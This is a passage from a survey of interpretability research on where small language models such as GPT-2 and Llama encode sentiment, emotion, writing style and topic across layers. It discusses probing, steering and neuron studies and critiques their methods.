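| 0 | 100 | 83.3 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 65.8 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 78.9 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 84.2 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 65.8 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 68.4 |
| 12 | 33.3 | 58.3 | 31.6 |

The embeddings already give a perfect score for adjectives, so the layers cannot improve on it. Accuracy for adverbs starts at chance and is much higher in the middle of the model. The tests are small, probably 12 items each for adjectives and verbs and 38 for adverbs, since the percentages are all multiples of a twelfth and a thirty-eighth respectively. With 38 items, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about 6 points. The difference between layers 0 and 6 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between layers 4 and 6 is only two adverbs.

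Despite the collapse at layer 12, a probe trained on labels might still find sentiment there. Because 2-means uses no labels, it finds whatever division among the vectors is largest. At the last layer, where the vectors mostly serve to predict the next word, that division evidently wasn't sentiment.

GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters, 24 layers) gave a similar result for adverbs. Accuracy rose from 50% at layer 7 to 94.7% at layer 11, then dropped before recovering to 84.2% at layer 20, and was back at 50% at layer 24. In both models, the sentiment of familiar adjectives can be read from the lowest layers up, but the form of sentiment that generalizes to a new kind of word and sentence is clearest near the middle.

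### Negation

A word's sentiment score can change across layers when the word is negated. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I am not uncertain", GPT-2 small's vectors for "fail", "doubt" and "uncertain" start on the negative side of the sentiment direction and move to the positive side within a few layers. Tigges and colleagues measured 27 negated examples and found that the negated word's score changed sign between layers 1 and 10 in 96% of them with the 2-means direction, and in 78 to 100% with the other four directions.

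Part of the mechanism is visible in single neurons. One neuron in the fourth layer activates on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". Its activation depends partly on an attention head in the second layer, which attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". Another neuron, in the sixth layer, activates on negative words after contractions such as "didn't". These examples are hand-picked, but they are consistent with the layers at which the scores change.

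### Whether the models use the direction

To test this, Tigges and colleagues swapped only the part of a vector that lies along the sentiment direction. They ran a model on a positive and a negative text of equal length and replaced a vector x from one run with

x′ = x − (x · d) d + (y · d) d

where y is the vector at the same place in the other run and d has length 1. The rest of x stays as it was. In Pythia-1.4B, swapping along the DAS direction in a single layer reversed the model's verdict on 53.5% of phrases from real film reviews. The 2-means direction reversed 14.8% and a random direction 0.6%.

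The direction that clustering finds affects the output, but it accounts for only a modest part of how the model judges real reviews. DAS does much better because it is trained to find directions that change the output. It may have found the direction the model uses, but Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit to a dataset or push the vectors outside their normal range.

Directions learned from the template worked best on real reviews near the middle of the model. Tigges and colleagues speculate that this is because models form a more abstract representation of sentiment there. Similarly, in Pythia-2.8B, the sentiment scores of a French passage made sense in the intermediate layers but not in the first two or so, probably because the tokenizer splits French words into uninformative pieces that the model first has to put together.

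The researchers also steered GPT-2 small by adding negative multiples of the direction to its stream at the first layer. As they increased the multiple, the model's continuations of an enthusiastic review became gradually more hostile but stayed readable. The experiment used a single prompt, but it shows that later layers can act on sentiment already present in the stream at the first layer. A peak in the middle layers therefore doesn't mean that the model doesn't use sentiment earlier.

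### How sentiment reaches the last word

To predict a word such as "great" or "terrible" after "Conclusion: This movie is", GPT-2 small has to move information about sentiment from the earlier adjective and verb to the final "is". Tigges and colleagues traced this to nine attention heads. Counting the first layer as layer 1, heads in layers 7 and 8 copy sentiment to the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own. Heads in layers 9 to 12 then read it from there, or directly from the adjective and verb, and write it to "is".

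The depth at which a researcher finds sentiment therefore depends on the token, so different answers can all be correct for the same model and sentence. In this sentence, a probe would find sentiment in the embeddings at "incredible", but probably not clearly before layer 7 at "movie" or layer 9 at "is".

Tigges and colleagues use the term "summarization" for the gathering of sentiment at neutral words. They studied it in more detail in Pythia-2.8B, the smallest model that could handle stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. The model had to predict whether one of them would feel "excited" or "nervous" about an invitation. Its preference for the right answer fell by 38% when the researchers swapped the information that attention heads read from the phrases about each person, but not from the commas after them. It fell by 37% when they swapped only the information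 read from the two commas.

The full stop after the phrase stating the preference mattered more when the rest of the story was further away. It mattered 0.29 times as much as the phrase itself when the story continued directly, and 1.15 times as much when 22 irrelevant tokens came in between.

The pattern also appeared in real film reviews. The researchers selected reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy to 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%. Nearly half of the direction's effect on accuracy therefore came from the commas, even though many commas don't come at the end of an opinion. However, the model has 2.8 billion parameters, and the experiment doesn't show which layers the effect occurs in.

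### A check on punctuation in other models

In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (2026), Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues tested how much models depend on punctuation in general. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma 2 2B to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At each layer, they set the vectors of full stops and question marks to zero, and in a second test they set all the other vectors to zero. Punctuation was necessary and sufficient for a correct answer in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

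The GPT-2 result is weaker support for summarization than it looks. In the last five layers, the question mark alone was sufficient, but it is also the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer, so keeping it preserves the vector that the output most depends on. The full stops are a better test. They were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers. When the researchers swapped the vector of the first full stop with one from another prompt, GPT-2's answers followed the swap most often at the fifth layer, so some information about a sentence seems to gather at the full stop that ends it.

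None of these questions involved sentiment. Chauhan and colleagues also trained the models differently, updating all of GPT-2's parameters but only small add-on matrices in the two larger models. Their results are a reason not to assume that sentiment is concentrated at commas in every model, but they don't directly contradict the finding in Pythia.

### Emotion in early or middle layers

Two papers differ on which layers encode emotion. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis et al., 2025) probed Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Its probes distinguished positive from negative film reviews best in the middle layers, with about 90% accuracy, but detected six emotions in Twitter messages best in the early layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2025) tested ten models and found emotion around the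 middle layers in all of them. In the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy stopped rising at layer 10 of 16.

Tak and colleagues used people's descriptions of events in their own lives, each labelled with one of 13 emotions. They prompted the model to give the emotion as the next word and kept only the texts for which its answer matched the label. A probe on the last token can therefore score well in the upper layers by reading the answer the model is about to give, even if those layers encode nothing else about the emotion.

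Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, tested whether texts and prompts explain the conflict. They trained linear probes on the last token with several datasets, including the Twitter messages that Di Palma and colleagues used and the life events that Tak and colleagues used. Each text came either with no instruction or with an instruction to identify the emotion. These are the accuracies (%) for six emotions in Llama 3.2 1B, counting the first layer as layer 1:

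| Texts | Instruction | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter messages | No | 48 | 55 | 55 | 54 | 53 | 54 |
| Twitter messages | Yes | 46 | 58 | 59 | 69 | 79 | 82 |
| Life events | No | 39 | 64 | 71 | 68 | 64 | 67 |
| Life events | Yes | 35 | 58 | 64 | 77 | 77 | 79 |
| Scenarios written by a language model | No | 55 | 88 | 93 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
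| Scenarios written by a language model | Yes | 49 | 76 | 83 | 91 | 93 | 95 |

With the instruction, accuracy peaks in later layers. Without it, accuracy on Twitter messages is almost flat from layer 4 on, peaking at 56% in layers 5, 6 and 8. Later layers are at most three points worse, though a researcher who looked only at the best layer would call this result "early". With the instruction, accuracy on these messages keeps rising until layer 15. For life events, the best layers without the instruction are 7 and 9. With it, accuracy rises by another 13 points between layers 7 and 10 and then almost levels off, close to where Tak and colleagues found their plateau.

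The results also depend on the texts. On the scenarios, which were meant to evoke one emotion strongly, the probe reaches 88% by layer 4 without any instruction, but it never gets above 56% on Twitter messages.

Maheswaran and Desarkar conclude that, given an instruction, the model keeps the emotion in its vectors because it needs it to predict the next word. Without one, later layers can replace the emotion with other information that helps predict the text. This is plausible, but in one of their own controls, a longer instruction with the same purpose gave 55% on Twitter messages at the last layer, the same as no instruction, while the short one gave 80%. Asking for the emotion is therefore not enough to produce the late rise. The wording also matters, perhaps because it affects whether the model predicts the emotion as the next word. Tak and colleagues report that changes in wording didn't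 affect their findings, but all of their prompts were designed to get the emotion as the next word.

### The choice of token

The last token of a Twitter message may be any word, and a left-to-right model uses its vector mainly to predict what comes next. When a request for the emotion follows the message, the model has to produce the answer at the last token. This resembles the film template in GPT-2 small, where sentiment is present at the adjective from the start but reaches the final "is" only in the upper layers.

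Tak and colleagues' attention data fit this explanation. In Llama 3.2 1B, the last token first attends strongly to emotional words in layer 9. When the researchers replaced the last token's attention outputs with those from a text about a different emotion, the answer changed to that emotion only if the replacement covered layers around 9 to 11. Information about emotion therefore reaches the last token around these layers, but the emotional words themselves may carry it in much earlier layers.

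Maheswaran and Desarkar couldn't fully reproduce that part. With a prompt that included worked examples, replacing attention or MLP outputs rarely changed the answer, even across five layers at once, and only replacing the residual stream in late layers worked well. They also used the last token throughout, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the token. Di Palma and colleagues compared six ways of combining tokens, including averages over the whole text, and found that the last token was not consistently the best. They point out that the last token can miss what comes earlier, as in "I'm happy because my name is XYZ". Nobody in this dispute seems to have averaged over only the words of the text while varying the instruction, which would be the most direct test.

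### Differences between models, and between emotions and words

Some of the conflict may come from differences between the models. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used the same texts to compute a vector for each of many emotions at every layer of two models. They then checked whether the main direction of variation among these vectors ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. In Gemma-4-E4B, this pattern was strong in the early layers and collapsed later. In Apertus-8B, it was absent early and emerged in the middle layers. At their best layers, the two models had similar correlations between this direction and the pleasantness of the emotions (0.76 and 0.83). Both models have well over a billion parameters, but their opposite patterns on identical texts suggest that standardizing datasets and prompts would not make all the results agree.

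Some of an emotion probe's accuracy can also come from vocabulary alone. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a linear probe for ten emotions was most accurate at layer 11, with similar results from layers 8 to 17. It got 63.6% right on new texts. A classifier that used only weighted word counts got 54.6%, so the model's vectors added nine points. On the Twitter messages, the probes on Llama 3.2 1B stay near 55% without an instruction. A similar baseline would help show whether those probes detect anything beyond words like "angry".

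One more experiment uses a small enough model, Gemma 3 1B, but its author has described it only in a forum post. The author had the model write two stories for each of 12 emotions and trained a sparse autoencoder on their vectors at layer 13 of 26. The author's main finding is that the features active for just one emotion didn't overlap with those of other emotions, which is true by definition. With only two stories per emotion, a feature could also be responding to a story's setting or characters. The author also reports that adding directions for pleasantness and excitement at layer 13 steered the model's text, but tested no other layer, so this can't show that emotion is concentrated in the middle layers.

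### Personal style

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, looked for individual writing styles in Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 7 billion parameters. They took texts that each user had written, such as news headlines, and had GPT-3.5 write generic versions for the same inputs. They then trained a logistic probe to separate the user's texts from the generic ones. They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random text by the user above a random generic one, where 0.5 is chance. The average AUC was above 0.85 at every layer and rose towards the later layers.

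The comparison is between one person's text and GPT-3.5's, so the probe may have learned to recognise GPT-3.5's writing rather than the person's style. To isolate personal style, it would have to tell apart users writing on the same subject. Even then, a high score in the first layers could come from simple habits. One user liked headlines like "Summer safety: tips for parents", so the tokens closest to that user's style direction included a colon, "for" and "ips" (the end of "Tips").

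Zhang and colleagues also steered the model by adding a user's style direction to one layer at a time. This worked best from about layer 15 on, a little below the middle of the model. They scored the output by how many words it shared with the user's actual text, so the score also depends on matching the content. Together, the probing and steering results suggest that personal style is present throughout this model and somewhat easier to use in its upper half.

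### Informal language

*A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) makes a better-controlled comparison. It tests Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter model with 42 layers, on English, Hebrew and Russian words that have both a literal and a slang sense. "Sick" is literal in "I think I better go home before I'm sick" and slang when it describes a car. Because the word is the same in both cases, its sense can't be read from its embedding.

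The researchers used sparse autoencoders at layers 9 and 20, less than a quarter and about half of the way up. For each feature, they computed how much more often it was active on slang than on literal uses:

Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

When the features were ranked by Δ in each language, 9 features at layer 9 and 10 at layer 20 were in the top 100 for all three languages. Across 10,000 random shuffles of the labels, this overlap averaged 0.74 features and never exceeded 7, so the observed overlap is very unlikely to be chance. Layer 9 therefore already contains information about informality that doesn't depend on the language.

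The model's representation of slang changed with depth. The number of features active on at least 5% of the slang tokens fell from 892 at layer 9 to 169 at layer 20. The shared features also pointed in more similar directions at layer 20. Their average similarity to each other was 7.8 times their typical similarity to random features, compared with 4.3 times at layer 9.

A more compact representation didn't make steering more effective. When Kialy and colleagues added the average direction of the shared features to the stream, the model's text became less formal, even in six languages that weren't used to find the features. At layer 20, the correlation between steering strength and formality ranged from −0.33 to −0.51 across languages. In the three original languages, the effect was somewhat stronger at layer 9. This conflicts mildly with Zhang and colleagues, whose steering worked best in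 the middle and later layers, but the two studies used different models, kinds of style and scoring methods. GPT-4o mini rated formality in the Kialy study, and its ratings correlated only moderately (0.62) with human readers' ratings.

Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that slang and literal uses also differ in meaning and emotion. "Sick" is unpleasant in its literal sense and praise as slang, so some of the features may track sentiment. They also tried layer 31 but left it out because hardly any features there passed their threshold for activity on these words. Three depths are too few to find a best layer, and nobody has run this test on a model the size of GPT-2 small.

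### Literary neurons in GPT-2 medium

*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) studied literary style in a small model, GPT-2 medium. It compared the model's activations on Herman Melville's story "Bartleby, the Scrivener" with those on a GPT-4 imitation of similar length. The study covered the 32,768 MLP neurons in layers 16 to 23, the last eight of the model's 24 layers. It averaged each neuron's activation over chunks of text and computed Cohen's d, the standardised difference between the neuron's averages on the two texts.

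Enkhbayar reports that 27,122 of these neurons, or 83%, distinguished Melville from the imitation, and concludes that the model processes style mainly in its late layers. The paper also states that layers 0 to 15 "show minimal discrimination", but gives no measurements for them. Enkhbayar left them out of the analysis because earlier research had linked late layers to meaning and style. The study therefore assumed, rather than showed, that the model processes style mainly in its late layers.

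The text and the tables also give different numbers. The largest effect in the text is a d of about 1.4, in layer 18, while the tables list 3.12 in layer 21 and 2.51 in layer 18. The average effect size is about 0.1 in the text and 0.45 in the tables. With a d of 1.4, the neuron's activations on Melville and on the imitation would overlap considerably, while with 3.12 they would hardly overlap.

The count of 27,122 is also too high because the statistical test treats overlapping chunks of text as independent samples. The study cut the texts into chunks of 512 tokens, each sharing 128 with the next, which gave 156 chunks of Melville and 153 of GPT-4. The overlap was probably larger than stated, since 156 such chunks would need about 60,000 tokens, and Melville's 14,000-word story has perhaps 20,000. The count also uses the ordinary threshold of p < 0.05, although the paper describes a strict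 correction for testing thousands of neurons at once.

Some of the neurons do respond to recognisable traits. According to Enkhbayar, several of the strongest activate on short words such as "said" and "took", and others at commas between clauses. This is evidence about vocabulary and punctuation in one story. As with the personal-style probes, the comparison is between a human writer and a GPT model, so a neuron that responds more strongly to Melville may just be responding to text that GPT-4 didn't write.

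Enkhbayar tested whether the neurons produce literary style by setting some of them to zero while the model wrote. Removing 50 neurons from layer 21 improved a style score by 25.7%, from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar interprets this as a paradox in which neurons that respond to good prose make the model worse at writing it.

A simpler explanation is the score itself, which combines the share of short words, sentence length and comma density. A rambling sentence full of "and then, and so, and" would score very well, and Enkhbayar concedes that the score may not capture literary quality. In a separate experiment, amplifying the neurons that respond more strongly to Melville also produced shorter words, longer sentences and more commas. If amplifying and removing such neurons both change the text in the same way, the change may come from disturbing the model and have little to do with what these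 neurons represent.

The results for smaller and larger interventions are also erratic. Removing one neuron made the score 13.4% worse, removing two left it unchanged, removing five made it 8% worse, and removing ten or more improved it. When Enkhbayar removed neurons from four layers at once, the score fell by 20.7%. The model picks its words partly at random, and the paper reports no comparison with removing random neurons, so it isn't clear that a second run would show the same gain from 0.793 to 0.997.

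## Where topic is found

Almost every noun in an article about astronomy is a clue to its topic, so a model may need very little processing to identify the topic. In GPT-2 small, some neurons in the first layer already respond to whether the surrounding text is about astronomy, religion or computer code. In a few recent comparisons of layers in small models, topic was easiest to detect near the top, which fits the popular summary, but the differences are often small or have another possible explanation.

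### Why predicting words rewards keeping track of topic

Nobody tells a language model the topics of its training texts. It still predicts words better if it estimates the topic, because a word like "telescope" is much likelier in some texts than in others. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, write the ideal prediction as an integral:

p(next word | text so far) = ∫ p(next word | θ) · p(θ | text so far) dθ

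Here θ is the document's hidden topic mixture, such as 70% astronomy and 30% politics for an article on NASA's budget. For every possible mixture, the formula takes the probability of the next word under that mixture, weights it by how plausible the mixture is given the text so far, and adds up the results. The earlier words affect the prediction only through these weights, so a model that had the weights could predict the next word without storing the earlier ones.

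The formula treats a text as exchangeable, meaning that shuffling its words doesn't change its probability. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeable sequences behave like independent draws from a hidden distribution. Real sentences aren't exchangeable, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" report different events, but both are about dogs, so the assumption is much more reasonable for topic than for syntax.

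Suppose a text is equally likely to be about astronomy or cookery, and the model reads "dust", "heat" and "planet". With invented word probabilities, the estimate changes like this:

| Word read | Probability in astronomy texts | Probability in cookery texts | Odds of astronomy to cookery | Chance of astronomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | | | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| dust | 0.002 | 0.001 | 2 : 1 | 67% |
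| heat | 0.001 | 0.003 | 2 : 3 | 40% |
| planet | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 20 : 1 | 95% |

"Heat" is evidence for cookery, but "planet" is much stronger evidence for astronomy. If "telescope" has a probability of 0.002 in astronomy texts and 0 in cookery texts, its predicted probability rises from 0.001 at the start to 0.0019 after the third word.

Each word multiplies the odds of a topic by a fixed ratio, which adds a fixed amount to the log odds. A single attention head can approximate the sum of these amounts by averaging over the earlier tokens, so a model can estimate the topic before the late layers.

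Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, tested the general idea on three-layer transformers they trained on artificial sequences. Some of the sequences consisted of random numbers whose average and spread varied between sequences. A probe on the vector at the tenth number could recover the average and spread of the first ten numbers, and the tenth number itself, but it recovered the other nine only roughly. The transformer had apparently stored a summary of the sequence rather than a list of its numbers.

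In another experiment, each symbol depended on one of four hidden states that changed over time, much as the subject of an article can change. A probe on the latest vector recovered the probabilities of the next state with 91% accuracy on average. A probe on the vector one symbol later recovered them with only 67% accuracy, though this figure varied widely between runs. The vectors seem to hold the current estimate more than earlier ones.

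Probes also recovered the estimate more accurately when there was more evidence. When the sequences were points inside one of 784 possible rectangles, a probe identified the right rectangle 87% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% of the time after 50. If topic works similarly, probes should identify it more accurately at the end of an article than near the beginning, whatever the layer, though none of these experiments compares layers.

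### Topic mixtures as a target for probes

To look for topic mixtures in real text, a researcher first needs to know the mixture of each document. Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), a statistical model from 2003, can provide an estimate. LDA describes each topic as a list of word probabilities. It assumes that an author produces each word by drawing a topic from the document's mixture and then drawing a word from that topic. With K topics, the probability of a word w is

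p(w | θ) = θ₁φ₁(w) + θ₂φ₂(w) + … + θ_Kφ_K(w)

where θₖ is the share of topic k in the document and φₖ(w) is the probability of w within that topic. In the article on NASA's budget, "telescope" has a probability of 0.7 × 0.002 = 0.0014 if it never occurs in the politics topic. Fitting LDA to a collection of texts means working backwards from the words to the topics and mixtures that explain them best. The researcher chooses K, and the topics come without names.

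*Deep de Finetti* trained linear probes to predict these mixtures from the vectors of GPT-2, BERT and Llama 2, a family of larger models from Meta. A prediction counted as correct if its largest topic matched the largest topic LDA found in the document. With 20 topics, the best accuracy was 62.9% on 20 Newsgroups (posts from online discussion groups) and 88.5% on WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles). The longer journal version of *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes similar topic experiments.

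Earlier layers did about as well on topic as later ones. This is the most direct evidence against topic being a late-layer property, but the paper gives no figures by layer. The WikiText-103 scores also come from only 60 documents, so an accuracy of 88.5% has a standard error of about 4 points. Moderate differences between layers could easily have gone unnoticed, but a topic signal that appeared only in the late layers would have been hard to miss.

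An untrained GPT-2 reached 27.3% on 20 Newsgroups and 58.1% on WikiText-103, far above the 5% expected from random guessing among 20 topics. Some topics are probably the largest in many documents, so a probe can often be right by guessing them. A probe can also learn which words go with which topic. The best scores among models of different sizes were 36 and 30 points higher, so training could have added at most that much in GPT-2.

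### When counting words is enough

LDA ignores word order, so once its topics are fixed, a document's topic mixture depends only on how often each word occurs. A probe could in principle recover that mixture from the average of the embeddings, before any layer has run. LDA is therefore a poor test of whether a model needs multiple layers to encode topic.

*Deep de Finetti* confirms this on synthetic data. It trained a transformer on documents generated with LDA, so the true topic mixtures were known. In the easiest setting, a probe on the transformer reached 82.8%, while a trained word embedder, which gives each word a vector regardless of its context, reached 85.8%, so the transformer's ability to process context brought no advantage there.

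Information about topic can enter a vector in several ways. In an astronomy article with the words "The telescope found a planet near the", the vectors for "telescope" and "planet" hold clues to the topic from the embedding layer onward. The vector for the final "the" holds none until attention brings in information from earlier words. In the last layers, that vector also has to make words like "star" likely, so the topic affects the prediction too.

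A probe on the average of all the tokens may therefore do well at the embedding layer, where a probe on the final "the" can do no better than guess the most common topic. As with sentiment in the film-review template, the layers where topic can be decoded depend on the token. To find where a model gathers topic information from context, a researcher has to probe tokens that don't themselves indicate the topic.

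### How embeddings and attention learn topics

Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, showed mathematically that either the embeddings or attention can encode most of the topic structure. They analysed a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, trained like BERT to fill in masked words. The training texts came from a simplified version of LDA in which every word belongs to exactly one topic.

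They first fixed attention so that the model averages the vectors of all the words in the text. The model scores each candidate for a masked word by the dot product of the candidate's embedding with this average. The best embeddings for the task give words from the same topic more similar vectors. If "frog", "toad" and "lizard" have similar vectors, a text that mentions frogs and toads raises the score of "lizard". With embeddings like these, the model gets close to the lowest possible error without learning where to attend.

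Li and colleagues then prevented the embeddings from encoding topic by giving each word its own coordinate, which made all pairs of embeddings equally similar, so attention had to learn the topics instead. Its value matrix, which determines what a head passes on from the words it attends to, learned to raise the scores of words from the same topic. With such a value matrix, the best attention weights are higher on average between words of the same topic than between words of different topics.

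In simulations, the value matrix grew during the first 400 training steps, and the key and query matrices, which set the attention weights, grew mainly between steps 400 and 1,000. The paper attributes the delay to the matrices' starting values. All of them start near zero, and the key and query matrices can each change only slowly while the other is small. The model therefore averages almost evenly over the whole text early in training and learns to attend selectively later.

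Because real words can belong to several topics and real models have more layers, Li and colleagues also tested pretrained models. They fitted LDA with 100 topics to Wikipedia text and kept the most typical words of each topic, about 15 for BERT. They then divided the average similarity between words from the same topic by the average similarity between words from different topics, and did the same for attention weights. A ratio of 1 means topic makes no difference.

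| Model | Embedding similarity (same topic / different topic) | Attention weight (same topic / different topic) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| ALBERT | 5.64 | 1.33 |
| BART | 2.80 | 1.35 |
| ELECTRA | 5.98 | 2.14 |
| RoBERTa | 6.44 | 1.40 |
| BERT, untrained | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The embeddings of all five trained models reflect topic, at least for words as unambiguous as "Mozart" and "calculus". BERT's similarity ratios fell to 1.11 and 1.22 when each topic had four times as many words. These ratios are a poor way to rank the models. If all of a model's embeddings share a large common component, every pair of words looks similar and the ratio stays near 1, however clearly the topics separate. The attention figures don't distinguish between layers, so they can't show which of BERT's layers gather topic information.

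### Topic neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small

In GPT-2 small, attention starts to gather topic information in the first layer. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, examined six of that layer's twelve heads. These heads spread their attention over a long stretch of the preceding text, and their weights depend only weakly on which words it contains. The weight that such a head gives to an earlier token is approximately

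weight = (position factor × word factor) / (sum of these products over all tokens)

The sum in the denominator depends on the whole text, which makes the head hard to analyse. But because these heads average over so many tokens, the denominator changes little within a text and only moderately between most texts. Gibson therefore replaced it with the value from one sample text. The six heads' combined contribution to a neuron's input then becomes a simple sum over the preceding words:

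contribution ≈ Σ posᵢ · c(wordᵢ)

Here posᵢ depends on how far back word i is, and c(word) is a fixed number for each word in the vocabulary. Gibson could calculate c(word) from the model's weights. The formula has nearly the same form as the sum of log odds in the example with "dust" and "planet". Gibson compares the neurons to naive Bayes classifiers, which also add up evidence word by word.

The method found hundreds of context-sensitive neurons among the 3,072 in the first layer. One gets large contributions from words such as "universe", "Jupiter" and "telescope", another from "God", "Christ" and "Lord", and another from "song", "album" and "guitar". Some neurons respond to style instead. One distinguishes British from American usage ("favour" and "centre" against "favor" and "center"), and another responds to informal words such as "kinda" and "weird". A neuron for sport responds to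 "coach" and "quarterback" but also to "gonna" and "legit", so it mixes topic with tone.

To test the approximation, Gibson put the word "the" at the examined position and left the rest of the text unchanged. "The" gives no clue to the topic, so differences in a neuron's input between texts had to come from the context. Across 1,000 web texts, the simple sum had a median correlation of 0.95 with the six heads' true contribution. It was less accurate for the Bible, where the share of very common words is unusual and changes the denominators.

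The published list of neurons probably looks tidier than the layer is. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, named the neurons from their 50 strongest words, and Gibson told it to leave out neurons that responded mainly to meaningless fragments. Gibson also measured the neurons' inputs but not their effect on GPT-2's predictions. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-2 small gathers topic information in its first layer, but not how much its predictions depend on that information.

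Gibson's result qualifies the earlier surveys of neurons. Geva and colleagues found neurons for themes mainly in the top 40% of a 16-layer model, and Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for kinds of document in the middle layers of Pythia. Gibson examined only one layer, so such neurons may well be more common in higher layers, but they can occur with few layers below them. Pythia could not have them in its first layer, because the MLP there receives no context.

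### Results that favour later layers

*Deep de Finetti* found little difference between layers, but some other results on small models favour the top layers. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) fed vectors from ERNIE-4.5-0.3B (300 million parameters) into a topic model for 20 Newsgroups. One measure was purity, the share of posts that come from the most common newsgroup in their topic. Purity was 50.1% with vectors from layer 6, 51.2% with layer 12 and 52.0% with the last layer.

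The two-point gain is small, and the coherence of the topics' top words was practically the same for all three layers (0.379, 0.377 and 0.381). The paper describes layer 6 as the middle of the model and layer 12 as three quarters of the way up, but these descriptions contradict each other. Its experiments included no layer below 6, so they don't show whether the first few layers would have done nearly as well.

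*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) found a steeper rise. It trained probes on the averaged token vectors of each layer in three GPT-2 models to predict which kind of task a prompt contained. Accuracy increased steadily with depth in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, it rose sharply in the second half and approached 90% in the final layers. This is at best indirect evidence about topic, because two prompts can contain different tasks on the same subject. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found that the best layer for topic was also the last in a 124-million-parameter diffusion model with GPT-2's architecture.

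A much larger comparison of text classification points to a lower layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained over 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models, at eight points in each layer. For language models, they recommend the normalised vectors that enter the MLP at 60% depth, which would be the seventh layer of a 12-layer model. Choosing the best location for each dataset would improve on the final layer's output, and this one location achieved 86% of that improvement on average. The recommendation is for classification in general, so the best depth for topic alone could differ.

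*Topic Aware Probing* (Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher, 2024) studied idioms and found that BERT-base and RoBERTa-base also have topic information in their intermediate layers. "Blow our own trumpet" is usually an idiom, but "An angel hovered over their heads, blowing a yellow trumpet" is literal. The models' ability to tell idiomatic uses from literal ones depended mainly on topic. This suggests that topic information below the top of a model can help settle what an ambiguous phrase means.

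A late peak can also come from the model's prediction of the next token, as with the emotion probes on Llama. In an astronomy article, a probe on the last layer can recognise the topic from predicted words like "planet" and "star", even if the model encoded it many layers earlier. The paper on ERNIE similarly attributes the last layer's advantage to its direct role in predicting the next token.

Researchers could check this by probing tokens whose next word hardly depends on the topic, such as "order" in "in order", where the next word is nearly always "to". If topic were readable at these tokens in the middle layers but harder to read in the last ones, the late peak at other tokens would probably come from the predicted words.

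## Syntax, tone and topic compared within the same model

The results for GPT-2 small do not give a consistent order for syntax, tone and topic. Linear probes found parts of speech best at layer 3, clustering sorted adverbs by sentiment best at layer 6, and Gibson found topic neurons in the first layer. These results put topic first, syntax second and tone third. But probes for the kind of task in a prompt, which is at least loosely related to topic, became more accurate through to the last layer of the same model. Topic comes last if that result is used instead of Gibson's.

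To order syntax, tone and topic by layer, a study needs to use the same model, the same method and tests of similar difficulty for all three. No study seems to have done this in a small left-to-right model. The closest studies compare sentiment with topic, or grammatical form with meaning.

### Why the model, the method and the difficulty have to match

Models can differ even on identical texts, as Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B did for the pleasantness of emotions. Changing the method can also reorder the properties within one model. For each of several linguistic tasks, *Probing via Prompting* kept the 96 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads that mattered most and averaged their layer numbers. Two kinds of ordinary probe put the tasks in the order that Tenney and colleagues had reported for BERT, starting with parts of speech. Other methods gave a different order, and the paper advises against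 basing claims about order on a single method.

Matching difficulty across distinctions is the hardest condition to meet. Reblitz-Richardson trained the same kind of probe for four distinctions at 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. The table shows how well word counts alone separate each pair of classes and how early in the model's training the probes succeeded. Probe accuracies are averages over the model's 16 layers.

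| What the probe had to tell apart | Word counts alone (%) | Training step at which probes reached 70% | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded and neutral words | 86 | 1,000 | 96.0 |
| Positive and negative adjectives | 80 | 2,000 | 97.6 |
| Right and wrong acts, judged from context | 63 | 5,000 | 76.9 |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 59 | 6,000 | 77.4 |

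The probes succeeded in the order that word counts predict. Two of the four tests concern morality, but one resembles the sentiment test and the other resembles the syntax test. The results by layer split the same way, since probes recognised morally loaded words well at every layer but read judgements from context most easily near the middle of the model. A researcher who compared an easy test of one property with a hard test of another could therefore find an apparent order that is unrelated to the properties.

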